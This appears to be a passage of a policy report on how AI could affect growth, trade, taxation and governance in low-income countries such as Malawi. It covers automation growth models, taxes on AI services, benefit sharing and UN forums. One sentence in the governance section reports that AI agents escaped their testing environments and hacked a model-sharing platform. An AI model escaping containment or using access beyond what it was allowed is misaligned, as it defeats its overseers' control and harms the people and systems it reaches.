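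AI can improve a country's trade balance when the people using it produce exports or goods that replace imports. If better forecasts helped Malawian farmers grow more maize, the country could spend less on imported food after a drought. A flower farm or garment factory could use AI to cut waste and meet foreign buyers' standards. These gains depend on farms and factories that can already sell what they make, and the poorest countries have few of them. Better schooling could eventually help create more, but a 10-year-old who learns fractions from the AI tutor Rori this year won't look for work until the mid-2030s.

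## What if machines can do almost all work?

By the mid-2030s, when today's 10-year-olds start looking for work, machines may be able to do many more jobs than they can now. The World Bank has projected AI exposure in 2035 under two scenarios. In the moderate scenario, 2.5 percent of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, and about a quarter of jobs in low- and middle-income countries would be exposed by 2035. In the advanced scenario, AI also becomes able to do routine manual work, and the yearly rate is 10 percent. Three-quarters of occupations would then be exposed by 2035, as would more than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, many of them on farms and in factories.

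Both rates are assumptions, and the World Bank considers the moderate one more likely. It also expects the spread of AI to matter more than further technical progress. In its baseline projection, the share of people using ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries grows more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap with high-income countries widens from 24 to 46 percentage points.

Even in the advanced scenario, people would do much of the work. Some economists have gone further and asked what would happen if machines could do nearly everything, including building more machines.

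### Where 18 percent growth comes from

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, sets out the model behind Coefficient Giving's post on the subject. Producing anything takes many tasks, and machines do a share $f$ of them while people do the rest. With $K$ machines and $L$ workers of productivity $A$, output is

$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{AL}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

When machines do half of the tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 41 percent, because there are no extra people to do the other half. When machines do nine-tenths, it raises output by 87 percent. When they do everything, output doubles, and an economy can grow as fast as it can build machines:

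$$g = s\,q - \delta$$

Here $q$ is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, $s$ is the share of output that people invest in more machines, and $\delta$ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh set $q$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at 10 percent, and in their scenario people end up investing 56 percent of output. The economy then grows 18 percent a year and doubles about every four years.

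Latham-Proença borrows this figure as a benchmark rather than a forecast. The figure depends heavily on how much people invest. If they invested 25 percent of output, close to the current world average, the same machines would produce growth of only 2.5 percent.

### Why a fixed delay opens a growing gap

In the model, the share of tasks that machines do rises along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain. A poor country follows the same curve some years later, because its workers are cheaper and its machines cost more to finance and run. The delay in years is

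$$D = h \log_2 R$$

where $h$ is the time it takes for the cost of machines to halve and $R$ is how many times less favorable the cost of machines relative to workers is in the poor country. If workers there cost a fifth as much per unit of output and machines cost twice as much, $R$ is 10. If machine costs halve every three years, the delay is $3 \times 3.32$, or about ten years. Reliable power and cheaper loans that brought machine costs down to the rich-country level would reduce $R$ to 5 and the delay to seven years.

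Latham-Proença gets a similar figure from history, using research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on 25 technologies, in which slower countries got the internet, personal computers and cellphones six to eight years after faster ones. He adds a few years because poor countries also use new technologies less intensively once they have them.

In the central scenario, rich countries take 15 years to automate everything, developing countries are ten years behind, and growth reaches 18 percent. After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries other than China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Coefficient Giving values each year cut from the delay at $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's annual output.

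A country that is ten years behind loses little when everyone grows slowly. If growth is 2 percent a year, the leader's income is 22 percent higher than the follower's. If growth is 18 percent, it is more than five times as high. The model counts only the 16 points of growth that AI adds, so the ratio between income without the delay and income with it becomes

$$e^{0.16 \times 10} = 4.95$$

The ratio keeps growing until the poor country finishes automating in year 25. After that it stays the same, since nothing in the model makes the poor country grow faster than the rich one.

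People in the delayed countries still become much richer. Under the central assumptions, their average income rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 after 25 years, a fifth of the roughly $108,000 it would reach without the delay. If AI added nothing to growth, it would reach about $7,800.

The loss from the delay shrinks quickly if machines can't do everything:

| Share of people's current tasks that machines take over | Growth at the end of the transition | Income without the delay, as a multiple of income with it |
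|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 4.95 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.8 |

### Four objections

Most economists expect AI to have a far smaller effect on growth. Potlogea and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, contrast Acemoglu's view that AI will raise American GDP by less than 2 percent over ten years with predictions that the world economy could grow by more than 30 percent a year. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD study of rich and large economies, estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade. At the top of that range, a ten-year delay would eventually cost a country about 9 percent of its income rather than 80 percent.

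Coefficient Giving replies that these forecasts don't assume full automation, and that people who expected AI to become powerful have been more accurate than skeptics over the past five years. But their accurate predictions were about what AI can do, and growth of 18 percent would also require power plants, mines and factories to expand at that pace.

Another objection is that machines may remain poor at physical work. Coefficient Giving concedes that its argument would then matter much less, because poor countries have many young workers and could specialize in exporting physical goods. Accounting would become cheap while shirts stayed relatively expensive, which would help countries that sell shirts. The future of low-income countries therefore depends more on progress in robotics than in office software.

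The model may also be too optimistic about poor countries. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, pointed out that many countries never completed earlier technological transitions. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about one twenty-fifth today, and much of the world still lacks reliable electricity. If a poor country stalled halfway through this transition and grew at 7.7 percent a year while rich countries grew at 18 percent, the gap would nearly triple every ten years.

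AI could also shorten the delay, for example by giving a Nigerian chemical plant engineering advice it can't get locally. Faster progress in machines shortens the delay automatically. If machine costs halved every 18 months, a tenfold disadvantage would take five years to overcome instead of ten. Within the model, it is therefore hard to justify combining a very fast takeoff in rich countries with a very long delay elsewhere.

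Cheap imports might matter more to a poor family than how its country compares with others. Suppose a family in Malawi lives on $1,000 a year and spends $300 of it on manufactured goods. If automation abroad cuts the price of those goods by 80 percent, the family saves $240, as much as it would gain from nearly nine years of growth at 2.5 percent. *AI meets trade* also finds that countries slow to adopt AI can benefit from cheaper imports. But the family still needs an income, and if it lives by making something that machines now make, the price of what it sells falls too. Korinek and Stiglitz describe this danger for whole countries.

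### What a country earns when its workers earn little

Full automation wouldn't push wages to zero, because a person could still sell an hour of work for what a machine would cost to do the same job, but that might be very little. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes such machines as artificial labor. They do a worker's job, but someone else can own them and collect what they earn. The paper cites research by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which labor's share of income approaches zero as computing power expands.

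Low wages would protect jobs in poor countries for a while. A barber in Lilongwe, for example, would keep his customers until a machine could cut hair for less than he charges. This delay holds back growth in the model, but it also gives people more years of paid work. After that, a country's income would come mainly from its land and minerals and from the machines its people own, at home or abroad.

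This makes GDP a poor guide to how well people live, because it includes what foreign-owned machines produce. Suppose a fully automated country produces $10 billion a year after replacing worn-out machines. Owners of land and minerals receive $500 million, and owners of machines receive $9.5 billion. If foreigners own nine-tenths of the machines and pay no tax, residents keep $1.45 billion. A 25 percent tax on the foreigners' profits would add about $2.1 billion, more than doubling what stays in the country. Ordinary people could therefore receive much less than the $22,000 average income in Coefficient Giving's scenario, since the model leaves out who owns the machines.

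*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would slow or end catch-up growth. Poor countries have grown quickly by using foreign machines and methods to make their workers more productive. If machines could run without workers, each country's relative income per person would depend roughly on how much capital it started with.

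Trammell and Patel don't expect natural resources to make much difference. Resources earn about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's. These limits matter less for the poorest countries because their economies are so small. The 25 low-income countries together produce well under 1 percent of world output, so even a tenth of the world's resource income would roughly double their combined income. Congo might see a gain of about that size from its resources, but Malawi probably wouldn't.

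Land and minerals might not become more valuable as other things got cheaper. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models what happens when machines can make most goods cheaply but land, energy connections and good locations stay scarce. Rents rise only if people spend less in total on the cheap goods. In the earlier refrigerator example, customers spent 30 percent less after the price halved, so they would have had more money left to bid for land. If they had bought three times as many refrigerators, they would have spent more on them and had less left for land, and rents would have fallen.

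### Attracting machines and taxing them

A country that owns few machines can try to attract investors who own them. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes this case in a 2026 essay that Dwarkesh Patel published. Erdil argues that once machines can do all the work, a country will no longer need an educated workforce to attract investors, who will look for natural resources, political stability and laws that let them build. He recommends fixing the electricity grid, protecting investors from seizure, removing rules that favor human workers, and reducing or abolishing taxes on profits. A badly run country that did all this could attract enormous investment, though he doubts that many will do it.

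Most of this advice is sensible, and a country that is at war or has no electricity will get few robots under any tax system. The advice on taxes is much harder to accept, because foreign factories helped Korea and Viet Nam mostly by paying workers. A factory that employs no one and pays no tax would leave its host country little more than the rent on the land.

But high taxes might drive the machines away. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new profits into the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade. At 18 percent, this takes less than three years. Countries could avoid undercutting one another by agreeing on a minimum tax, but the faster capital grows, the more each would gain by breaking the agreement.

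Land and minerals can't be moved abroad, so a poor country's government would be safer charging for those. It could lease sites for solar farms and data centers at a rent that rises with the value of what they produce, and tax the machines lightly. This works only if investors want that particular site, because a country with ordinary land has to compete with every other country that has some.

### Could a poor country buy shares?

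A country can earn money from machines it doesn't host by buying shares in the companies that own them, usually through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a government's savings. *Lead, Own, Share* (Jacobine, 2025) proposes making such funds a foundation of national policy on advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, none of which is poor, have begun planning AI-focused funds.

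Suppose Malawi saved $100 million a year for 15 years, about a tenth of what it earns from exporting goods.

| Yearly return | Value of the fund after 15 years | Value per person | Yearly income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.2 billion | $98 | $5 |
| 18% | $6.1 billion | $277 | $50 |

At ordinary returns, the money in the fund would be better spent on medicine or power lines. At an 18 percent return, the fund would still pay only $50 per person, but if Malawi withdrew nothing for another 15 years, it would be worth about 12 times as much. A small fund could therefore be a reasonable hedge against the possibility that Malawi's labor loses most of its value. Norway's fund holds more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and Malawi would need over $6 trillion to match that.

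The fund might not earn 18 percent even if AI transformed the economy. Share prices already reflect some of what investors expect, and Prospect warns that governments buying into AI now could end up with expensive stakes in companies that mostly trade with one another. Trammell and Patel add that some of the best returns go to large investors in private companies. Malawi could more easily buy a cheap index fund covering thousands of listed companies, including chipmakers, power companies and mines, and wouldn't have to guess which AI company would do best.

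Borrowing to buy shares would be much riskier than saving. Malawi would profit if it borrowed at 9 percent and its shares returned 18 percent. But if share prices halved, it would still owe the whole loan, as Mozambique did after borrowing against its gas.

Rich countries may not have to buy their shares in AI companies. According to Prospect, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed giving 5 percent of the company to an American sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI has a reason to give the United States shares because the country can regulate or tax it. Malawi can't, so it would have to buy its shares unless foreign governments or companies gave it some.

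### The intelligence curse

Owning capital helps ordinary people only if their government shares the income. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that AI would give governments less reason to do so. Today a government that builds schools, roads and honest courts gets more productive citizens, who pay more tax. Companies pay and train people because they need their work. If AI does the work, governments and companies don't get much back from investing in people, and people who earn little have less power to demand anything.

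Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse but expect AI's effects to be worse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to work as soldiers and officials. AI wouldn't run out and could eventually do those jobs too.

One of Drago and Laine's own examples shows that rulers with similar incomes can behave very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine cite, argue that such differences arise because threats of revolt persuade some rulers to win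 support by providing public services. Drago and Laine answer that a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracies. They think redistribution could become easier, because a government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. Voters could still demand a share even if employers didn't need them. People might also retain power through their ability to cause damage. The argument about redistribution holds only as long as democracy lasts. Drago and Laine also think escaping the curse probably requires democracy, but they point out that few countries are as democratic and well run as Norway, which has managed its oil money well.

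The government of a low-income country probably wouldn't receive much of the AI revenue that Drago and Laine have in mind, because the AI companies are elsewhere. AI Frontiers points out that countries with a large part in the AI industry could use its profits to support displaced workers, while others would have little to redistribute. The more immediate danger is that foreigners lose interest in a poor country's workers. Foreign buyers taught Egyptian weavers to make better rugs because they wanted to sell the rugs. If a machine could weave them, nobody would have a commercial reason to teach the weavers.

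A poor government that did find a new source of income, such as leasing land for data centers, would face the same temptations as governments that rely on mining revenue. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. A government that wants citizens to share in such income therefore has good reason to publish its contracts and strengthen its courts and auditors before the money arrives.

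## What do poor countries need from international AI rules?

Publishing contracts and strengthening courts won't help a low-income country tax an AI company that has no office there. Foreign governments and companies also decide whether the country receives a share of AI's profits, which models and chips it can use, and how fast the technology advances. What a poor country should want from those decisions depends on its main sources of income.

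### Taxing a service sold from abroad

Suppose a bank in Malawi pays a local call center $1 million a year. The call center spends $700,000 on wages and $200,000 on other costs, which leaves a profit of $100,000. If the workers pay 15 percent of their wages in income tax and the company pays 30 percent of its profit, the government collects $135,000.

A foreign company then offers an AI service that does the same work for $900,000. The company has no staff or office in Malawi, so under the usual rules Malawi can't tax its profit. The bank saves $100,000 and pays $30,000 more in tax, but the government is still $105,000 worse off and the workers have lost their jobs. If the AI service cost only $500,000, the tax on the bank's extra profit would more than replace the lost revenue. As in Levy Yeyati's model, the result depends on how much of the saving the supplier keeps.

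Malawi could tax the payment itself. If the bank had to withhold 10 percent of what it owed the supplier, the government would collect $90,000. Tax officials call this gross taxation because the supplier cannot deduct its costs. The tax is easy to collect, but it takes the entire profit of a supplier with a 10 percent margin and only a quarter of the profit of one with a 40 percent margin.

Taxing profit avoids that problem but raises much less. *The UN tax convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, from ICTD, a research center on tax in developing countries, describes a shortcut in the UN's model tax treaty. The shortcut multiplies the company's local revenue by its profit margin and lets the customer's country tax 30 percent of the result. The AI supplier would owe nothing if it made no profit. With a 20 percent margin, it would have $54,000 of taxable profit in Malawi and owe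 about $16,000.

The supplier might respond to a gross tax by raising its price. If it already charges whatever price earns it the most, a tax on revenue at rate $t$ affects that choice as if the cost of serving each customer had risen from $c$ to

$$\frac{c}{1-t}$$

A 10 percent tax on a service that costs 20 cents to run and sells for a dollar is like adding 2 cents to its cost, so the price should barely change. If the service costs 80 cents to run, the tax is like adding 9 cents. Companies don't always behave this way, though. Google added surcharges to advertising bills in Britain and several other countries that taxed its digital revenue.

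### Digital services taxes and the UN talks

Some governments already tax the local revenue of foreign digital companies. Uganda, a low-income country, has charged 5 percent since 2023, a rate that would raise $45,000 in the bank example. The main threat to such taxes is American trade policy. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose 2026) reports that the United States has used or threatened trade measures against them, and has threatened nine trading partners with higher tariffs to try to get promises on digital taxes and other digital rules. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, to keep trade talks going. A country that depends on selling garments to Americans would find it even harder to refuse American demands.

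UN members are negotiating a tax convention with a protocol, or side agreement, on services sold across borders. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) summarizes the July draft. The draft would let the customer's country tax "automated digital services," such as cloud computing, up to a maximum rate that negotiators haven't set. The supplier could choose to pay tax on its profit instead.

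The draft defines these services as needing "minimal human involvement." According to Tax Justice Network's *Fifth Session Summary Report* (2026), African governments asked in August to change this to "no or minimal," so that the definition clearly covers AI working by itself. They also asked to add AI services to the list of examples, and defended gross taxation as the only method many of their tax offices can realistically enforce. Several European governments, Japan and the United Arab Emirates objected that it could tax the same income twice and discourage investment.

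European governments also want each country to choose which of its existing tax treaties the protocol would override. That dispute matters less to the poorest countries. ICTD calculates that tax treaties cover only 11 percent of the services that low-income countries import, compared with 81 percent worldwide. Most low-income countries are therefore already free to tax these payments, and joining the protocol could limit the rates they charge, including those of digital services taxes like Uganda's.

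In return, the supplier's home country would have to subtract the foreign tax from what the supplier owes at home. Most large service-exporting countries don't do this for remote services unless a treaty requires it, so suppliers have more reason to pass the tax on to customers. But the United States has left the talks, and unless it returns, the protocol won't secure this relief for American AI companies, the suppliers that matter most here.

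Negotiators began another session in Nairobi on November 30, 2026, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, and are due to submit final texts in September 2027. A simple majority can settle disputes over the protocol if consensus fails, which helps African governments win votes but doesn't oblige rich countries to sign. A low-income country would do better to start collecting a modest withholding tax now than to wait.

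### The end of the WTO moratorium

Customs duties are another way to charge foreign suppliers. In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to impose duties on "electronic transmissions." They renewed this moratorium every few years, apart from two temporary lapses, until March 2026. At a meeting in Cameroon that month, the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two more years. The members reached no agreement, so the moratorium expired. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Türkiye for blocking a deal that 164 members supported.

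Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. But the WTO's General Council reached no decision at its October meeting, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, so no worldwide rule now prevents these duties. Groups of countries have made their own promises instead. Jose reports that 67 members plan to apply an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans duties among them, and that 23 members made a separate pledge in May. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the 67-member agreement has any standing at the WTO.

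Nobody charged such duties under the moratorium, and Jose doesn't expect many countries to start soon. A customs office would have to decide what a chatbot's answer is worth, which country it came from and when it crossed the border. WTO members never agreed on what the moratorium covered. Some thought it applied only to the signal, which would have left them free to tax the film or software it carried. Others thought it covered everything sent over a network, including services.

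Governments that want to charge duties on digital imports hope to replace revenue they lost when products such as books and films went online, and to protect young local companies from large foreign ones. But Malawi's market is too small to support an AI industry even with tariff protection, and the duty would raise costs for a flower farm or clinic that uses foreign AI. A sales tax that treats local and foreign suppliers alike would raise money with less damage. African countries could protect a larger regional market, since their free trade area's digital protocol already promises duty-free treatment only for digital products that originate within the area.

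Low-income countries therefore didn't gain much when the moratorium expired. They still have little reason to promise never to charge these duties, especially while the United States is pressing them to give up digital services taxes too. Jose warns that some of the new pledges also lack the exceptions that trade agreements normally contain.

### Sharing AI's profits

The taxes above apply only to AI sold within a country. If Malawi loses export income because a machine in Ohio sews shirts, it has no transaction to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that no international system makes the winners compensate the losers in such cases, and that governments have little political reason to create one.

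They propose changing the rules that decide who receives the profits in the first place. One reform would divide a multinational's worldwide profit among countries by formula, so that it couldn't move profit to a tax haven through artificial prices between its own subsidiaries. If the formula used only sales, a country with tax rate $\tau$ would collect

$$\tau\,\Pi\,\frac{S_c}{S}$$

where $\Pi$ is the company's worldwide profit, $S$ its worldwide sales and $S_c$ its sales in that country. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion on sales of $50 billion and sells $5 million of services in Malawi. At a 30 percent rate, Malawi would collect $300,000. A formula based on employees would give it nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a formula based only on sales may also disadvantage poor countries, whose people can't afford to buy much.

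They also support a global minimum tax on corporate profits. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum in 2021, but a January 2026 deal exempted American multinationals from the tax's main international rules.

The windfall clause would share AI profits more directly, by having AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI. In one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

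World output is now roughly $120 trillion. Under the clause, a company that made $130 billion, which very few have ever done, would owe only $100 million, or about 14 cents for each person in a low-income country. If it made $2.4 trillion, it would owe about $250 billion, which is more than all current foreign aid. Divided among the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries, that would be around $350 each per year, but the clause doesn't reserve the money for them.

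Signing the clause today would cost a company little because it would probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the clause to be a legally binding contract and argued that American corporate law would probably allow it. No major AI company appears to have signed one. Companies can also change such promises. In 2019 OpenAI capped investors' returns and promised any excess to its nonprofit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit instead received about a quarter of the shares and does not have to spend the proceeds in poor countries.

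*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) covers sharing computing power and access to AI systems as well as money. Governments might offer these in exchange for a country's agreement to safety rules, which could give companies and rich countries a selfish reason to share. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund, financed by voluntary contributions, to help developing countries build AI skills and obtain data and computing power. That is about $4 per person in low-income countries. At present, Uganda's 5 percent tax is more dependable than any of these proposals because Uganda can enforce it by law.

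### Would the money act like oil revenue?

The best evidence on what a large inflow of money does to a poor area comes from western Kenya. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied what happened when the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. They randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money, and varied how many villages in each area did. In the peak year, the transfers were worth more than 15 percent of the local economy.

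Each dollar raised local output and income by about $2.50, because recipients bought things from neighbors, who then spent more themselves. Households that received nothing also spent about 13 percent more. Average prices rose by only about 0.1 percent. Many local businesses seem to have had spare capacity. A mill owner who spends half the day waiting for customers, for example, can grind more maize without buying another machine.

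A permanent inflow to a whole country could have different effects. Shops in the Kenyan villages were able to restock from the rest of the country, and the program was too small to affect the exchange rate. At $350 per person, Malawi would receive $7.7 billion a year, more than seven times what it earns from exporting goods. Once its mills and shops were busy all day, further spending would push up wages and cause Dutch disease.

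How much that matters depends on when the money arrives. The windfall clause pays large sums only if a company earns more than 1 percent of world output, and by then machines might already do most of the export work that Dutch disease would harm. A smaller transfer that arrived while Malawi could still build garment factories might hurt its growth prospects more.

The political risks also resemble those of oil, including borrowing against money that never comes. But a foreign fund can pay citizens directly through their phones, as GiveDirectly did, which a mining company usually can't do, and a ruler can't take over the source of the money. Citizens would then depend on a foreign company or government, which could stop paying. It would be sensible to start with small payments to households and to forbid governments to borrow against future payments.

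### Access to models and chips

Poor countries also need AI at a price close to what it costs to run. In the earlier example, an agent could do a $10 task for $1, but the supplier's bargaining power let it charge $5.50. If a local company could run a free model of similar quality for $1.50, the supplier couldn't charge much more than that. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, therefore lower prices even for customers who keep using the supplier's agent.

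No rule requires companies to release open models, and they can stop at any time. Governments can make releasing them easier or harder. The European Union's AI law, for example, exempts many open models from some paperwork, but not those classified as capable of causing large-scale harm.

A country also needs computing power to run a model. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. The Trump administration scrapped the plan that May, before companies had to comply. Some of the poorest countries face older restrictions. In 2023, the United States began requiring licenses to ship advanced AI chips to countries under its arms embargoes, including Congo, Somalia and Sudan.

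For most low-income countries, cost is a bigger obstacle to getting advanced chips than export restrictions are. A thousand chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 million, not counting the data center and its power connection. Renting computing power abroad is usually cheaper, so these countries have more to gain from a guarantee that suppliers won't suddenly cut them off than from a right to buy chips.

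Korinek and Stiglitz want poor countries to be able to use patented technology for free before the patents expire elsewhere. Inventors would lose little because they earn most of their money in rich countries. Least developed countries already have a WTO exemption from most patent rules until July 2034. The exemption lets their governments allow local firms to copy patented drugs, but it helps less with AI because firms can't copy a model if its developer keeps it secret. For AI, voluntary model releases and publicly funded research are therefore more useful than patent reform.

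Competition policy could also lower prices. The United States and China have a reason to protect their own AI companies because they share in the profits those companies earn abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that developing countries create a joint competition authority. A regional commission in Lilongwe is already a small version of this, reviewing mergers that affect about 20 African countries. It could object if a cloud company tried to tie African customers to its own AI models, although the company might threaten to leave a market that provides little of its revenue.

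### Faster or slower?

Poor countries have reasons to want both slower and faster AI progress. In the earlier factory example, a slower fall in the cost of automation let the exporter keep its orders for about six more years. A country could use that time to train workers and earn the money to build ports and power lines.

Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, nearly all of them in Africa. If AI helped researchers develop a vaccine that halved those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to about 1.5 million more deaths. In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, average income in developing countries after 25 years is almost three times what it would be if AI added nothing to growth, even though those countries adopt AI ten years late. Slowing all AI development could therefore hurt poor countries more than losing some factories would.

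Poor countries would do better if rich countries slowed the replacement of low-wage workers without slowing medical research. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that tax systems in rich countries often favor equipment over workers, which encourages companies to automate even when the savings are small. Removing that advantage would give exporters in poor countries more time without delaying a malaria vaccine. A pause in training more powerful AI models could hold back drug discovery as well as robots, although teachers in Ghana could keep using the AI math tutor they already have.

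The case for slowing down is stronger when an AI system could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone create a deadly virus or by escaping human control. Low-income countries have about 9 percent of the world's people and would probably suffer at least that share of the deaths. But they produce less than 1 percent of the world's output and would receive very little of the profit that led a company to take the risk. Their health systems would also cope worse. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID vaccine.

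Experts disagree widely about how likely such catastrophes are. But a company deciding whether to release a risky system has little reason to consider deaths in Malawi, so poor countries should want outside testing and liability for harm abroad. Testing could delay some useful systems and restrict open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Poor countries could accept strict rules for the most powerful models with fairly little loss to everyday users, because less capable models can often handle tutoring, translation and farm advice. They would lose more if those rules also kept medical researchers from using the best systems.

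### Why poor countries want different rules

| | Service exporter, such as the Philippines | Mineral exporter, such as Congo | Farming economy, such as Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Low taxes on services sold across borders | Rules against shifting profits abroad | Freedom to tax foreign AI services |
| Access | The best models, as early as foreign rivals get them | Cheap tools for tax auditors and mines | Cheap models that work by phone in local languages |
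| Pace | Slower automation of office work | Fast construction of data centers and power grids | Fast medical and farm research, slower progress in robots |

The draft UN services protocol creates a conflict between the Philippines and Malawi because it covers work done by people as well as by AI. If a British bank pays a Philippine call center, the protocol would let Britain tax the payment. A 10 percent tax on the gross payment would take the whole profit of a call center with a 10 percent margin, unless the call center chose to pay tax on profit instead. ICTD finds that countries that export more services than they import have the least direct reason to sign. India nevertheless supports strong taxing rights for the customer's country, though its negotiators also want to improve the option to pay tax on profit.

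Congo has more to gain from rules on multinational mining companies than from a tax on AI services. A formula that splits profits among countries based on where companies make their sales would hurt Congo, because its copper goes mainly to foreign buyers. Congo would want the formula to count where companies mine.

Congo also has mixed interests in how AI develops. New data centers and power lines raise demand for copper, but better engineering could reduce how much each one needs. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, resource owners receive a fixed share of world output, and resource-saving technology lowers that share. If the share fell from 10 to 8 percent while world output rose by 15 percent, resource owners would earn 8 percent less.

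Some countries' own interests conflict. Kenya buys foreign AI and also exports services, so it would gain revenue from taxing imported services but could lose foreign customers if their governments taxed its exports.

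## How much influence do poor countries have over AI rules?

Low-income countries can vote in the United Nations, but companies and other governments make most of the important decisions about AI in meetings these countries don't attend. Low-income countries have more say over the price and use of AI at home than over how companies build it.

| Forum | What it produces | Role of low-income countries |
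|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion and a summary by the chairs | Attend on equal terms |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Reports on the evidence | Vote on who serves |
| UN Security Council | Only discussion of AI safety so far | Congo, Liberia and Somalia hold temporary seats in 2026 |
| Paris Call | Voluntary promises by governments and companies | One signed |
| US–China talks | Agreements between the two governments | Absent |
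| White House accord | Voluntary promises by American companies | Absent |

### Inside the UN

The UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote, created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess what AI can do and what harm it may cause. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting whose outcomes are not binding. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, over the objections of the United States.

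Secretary-General António Guterres argues that the panel gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This is very useful to a government with no AI specialists. For example, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

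On November 23, 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had already called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

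A year is probably too short, since the UN tax convention will have taken nearly four years even if negotiators finish on time. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will have to persuade governments. The United States will be hard to persuade. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

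### Outside the UN

In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven AI agreements and initiatives from outside the UN system, such as the G20's AI principles. The World Bank reports that every member of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in Africa.

Sierra Leone has since signed the Paris Call, a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron arranged in November 2026. It is the only low-income country among the nine governments listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), though Stanciuc (2026) counted only six governments in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Governments that signed recognize the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Poor countries have good reason to want that, but the United States,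 China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

The United States and China have also made a narrow deal on AI incidents, and no other country takes part in their talks. The White House accord is between President Trump and AI companies. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Customers in Malawi would benefit if the auditors found a dangerous flaw, but nothing obliges the auditors to check how a model performs in Malawi's languages.

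Technical standards get less attention but could affect poor countries more directly, because companies that sell in many countries use them to show that their products are safe. Only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards come from developing countries.

### What can votes achieve?

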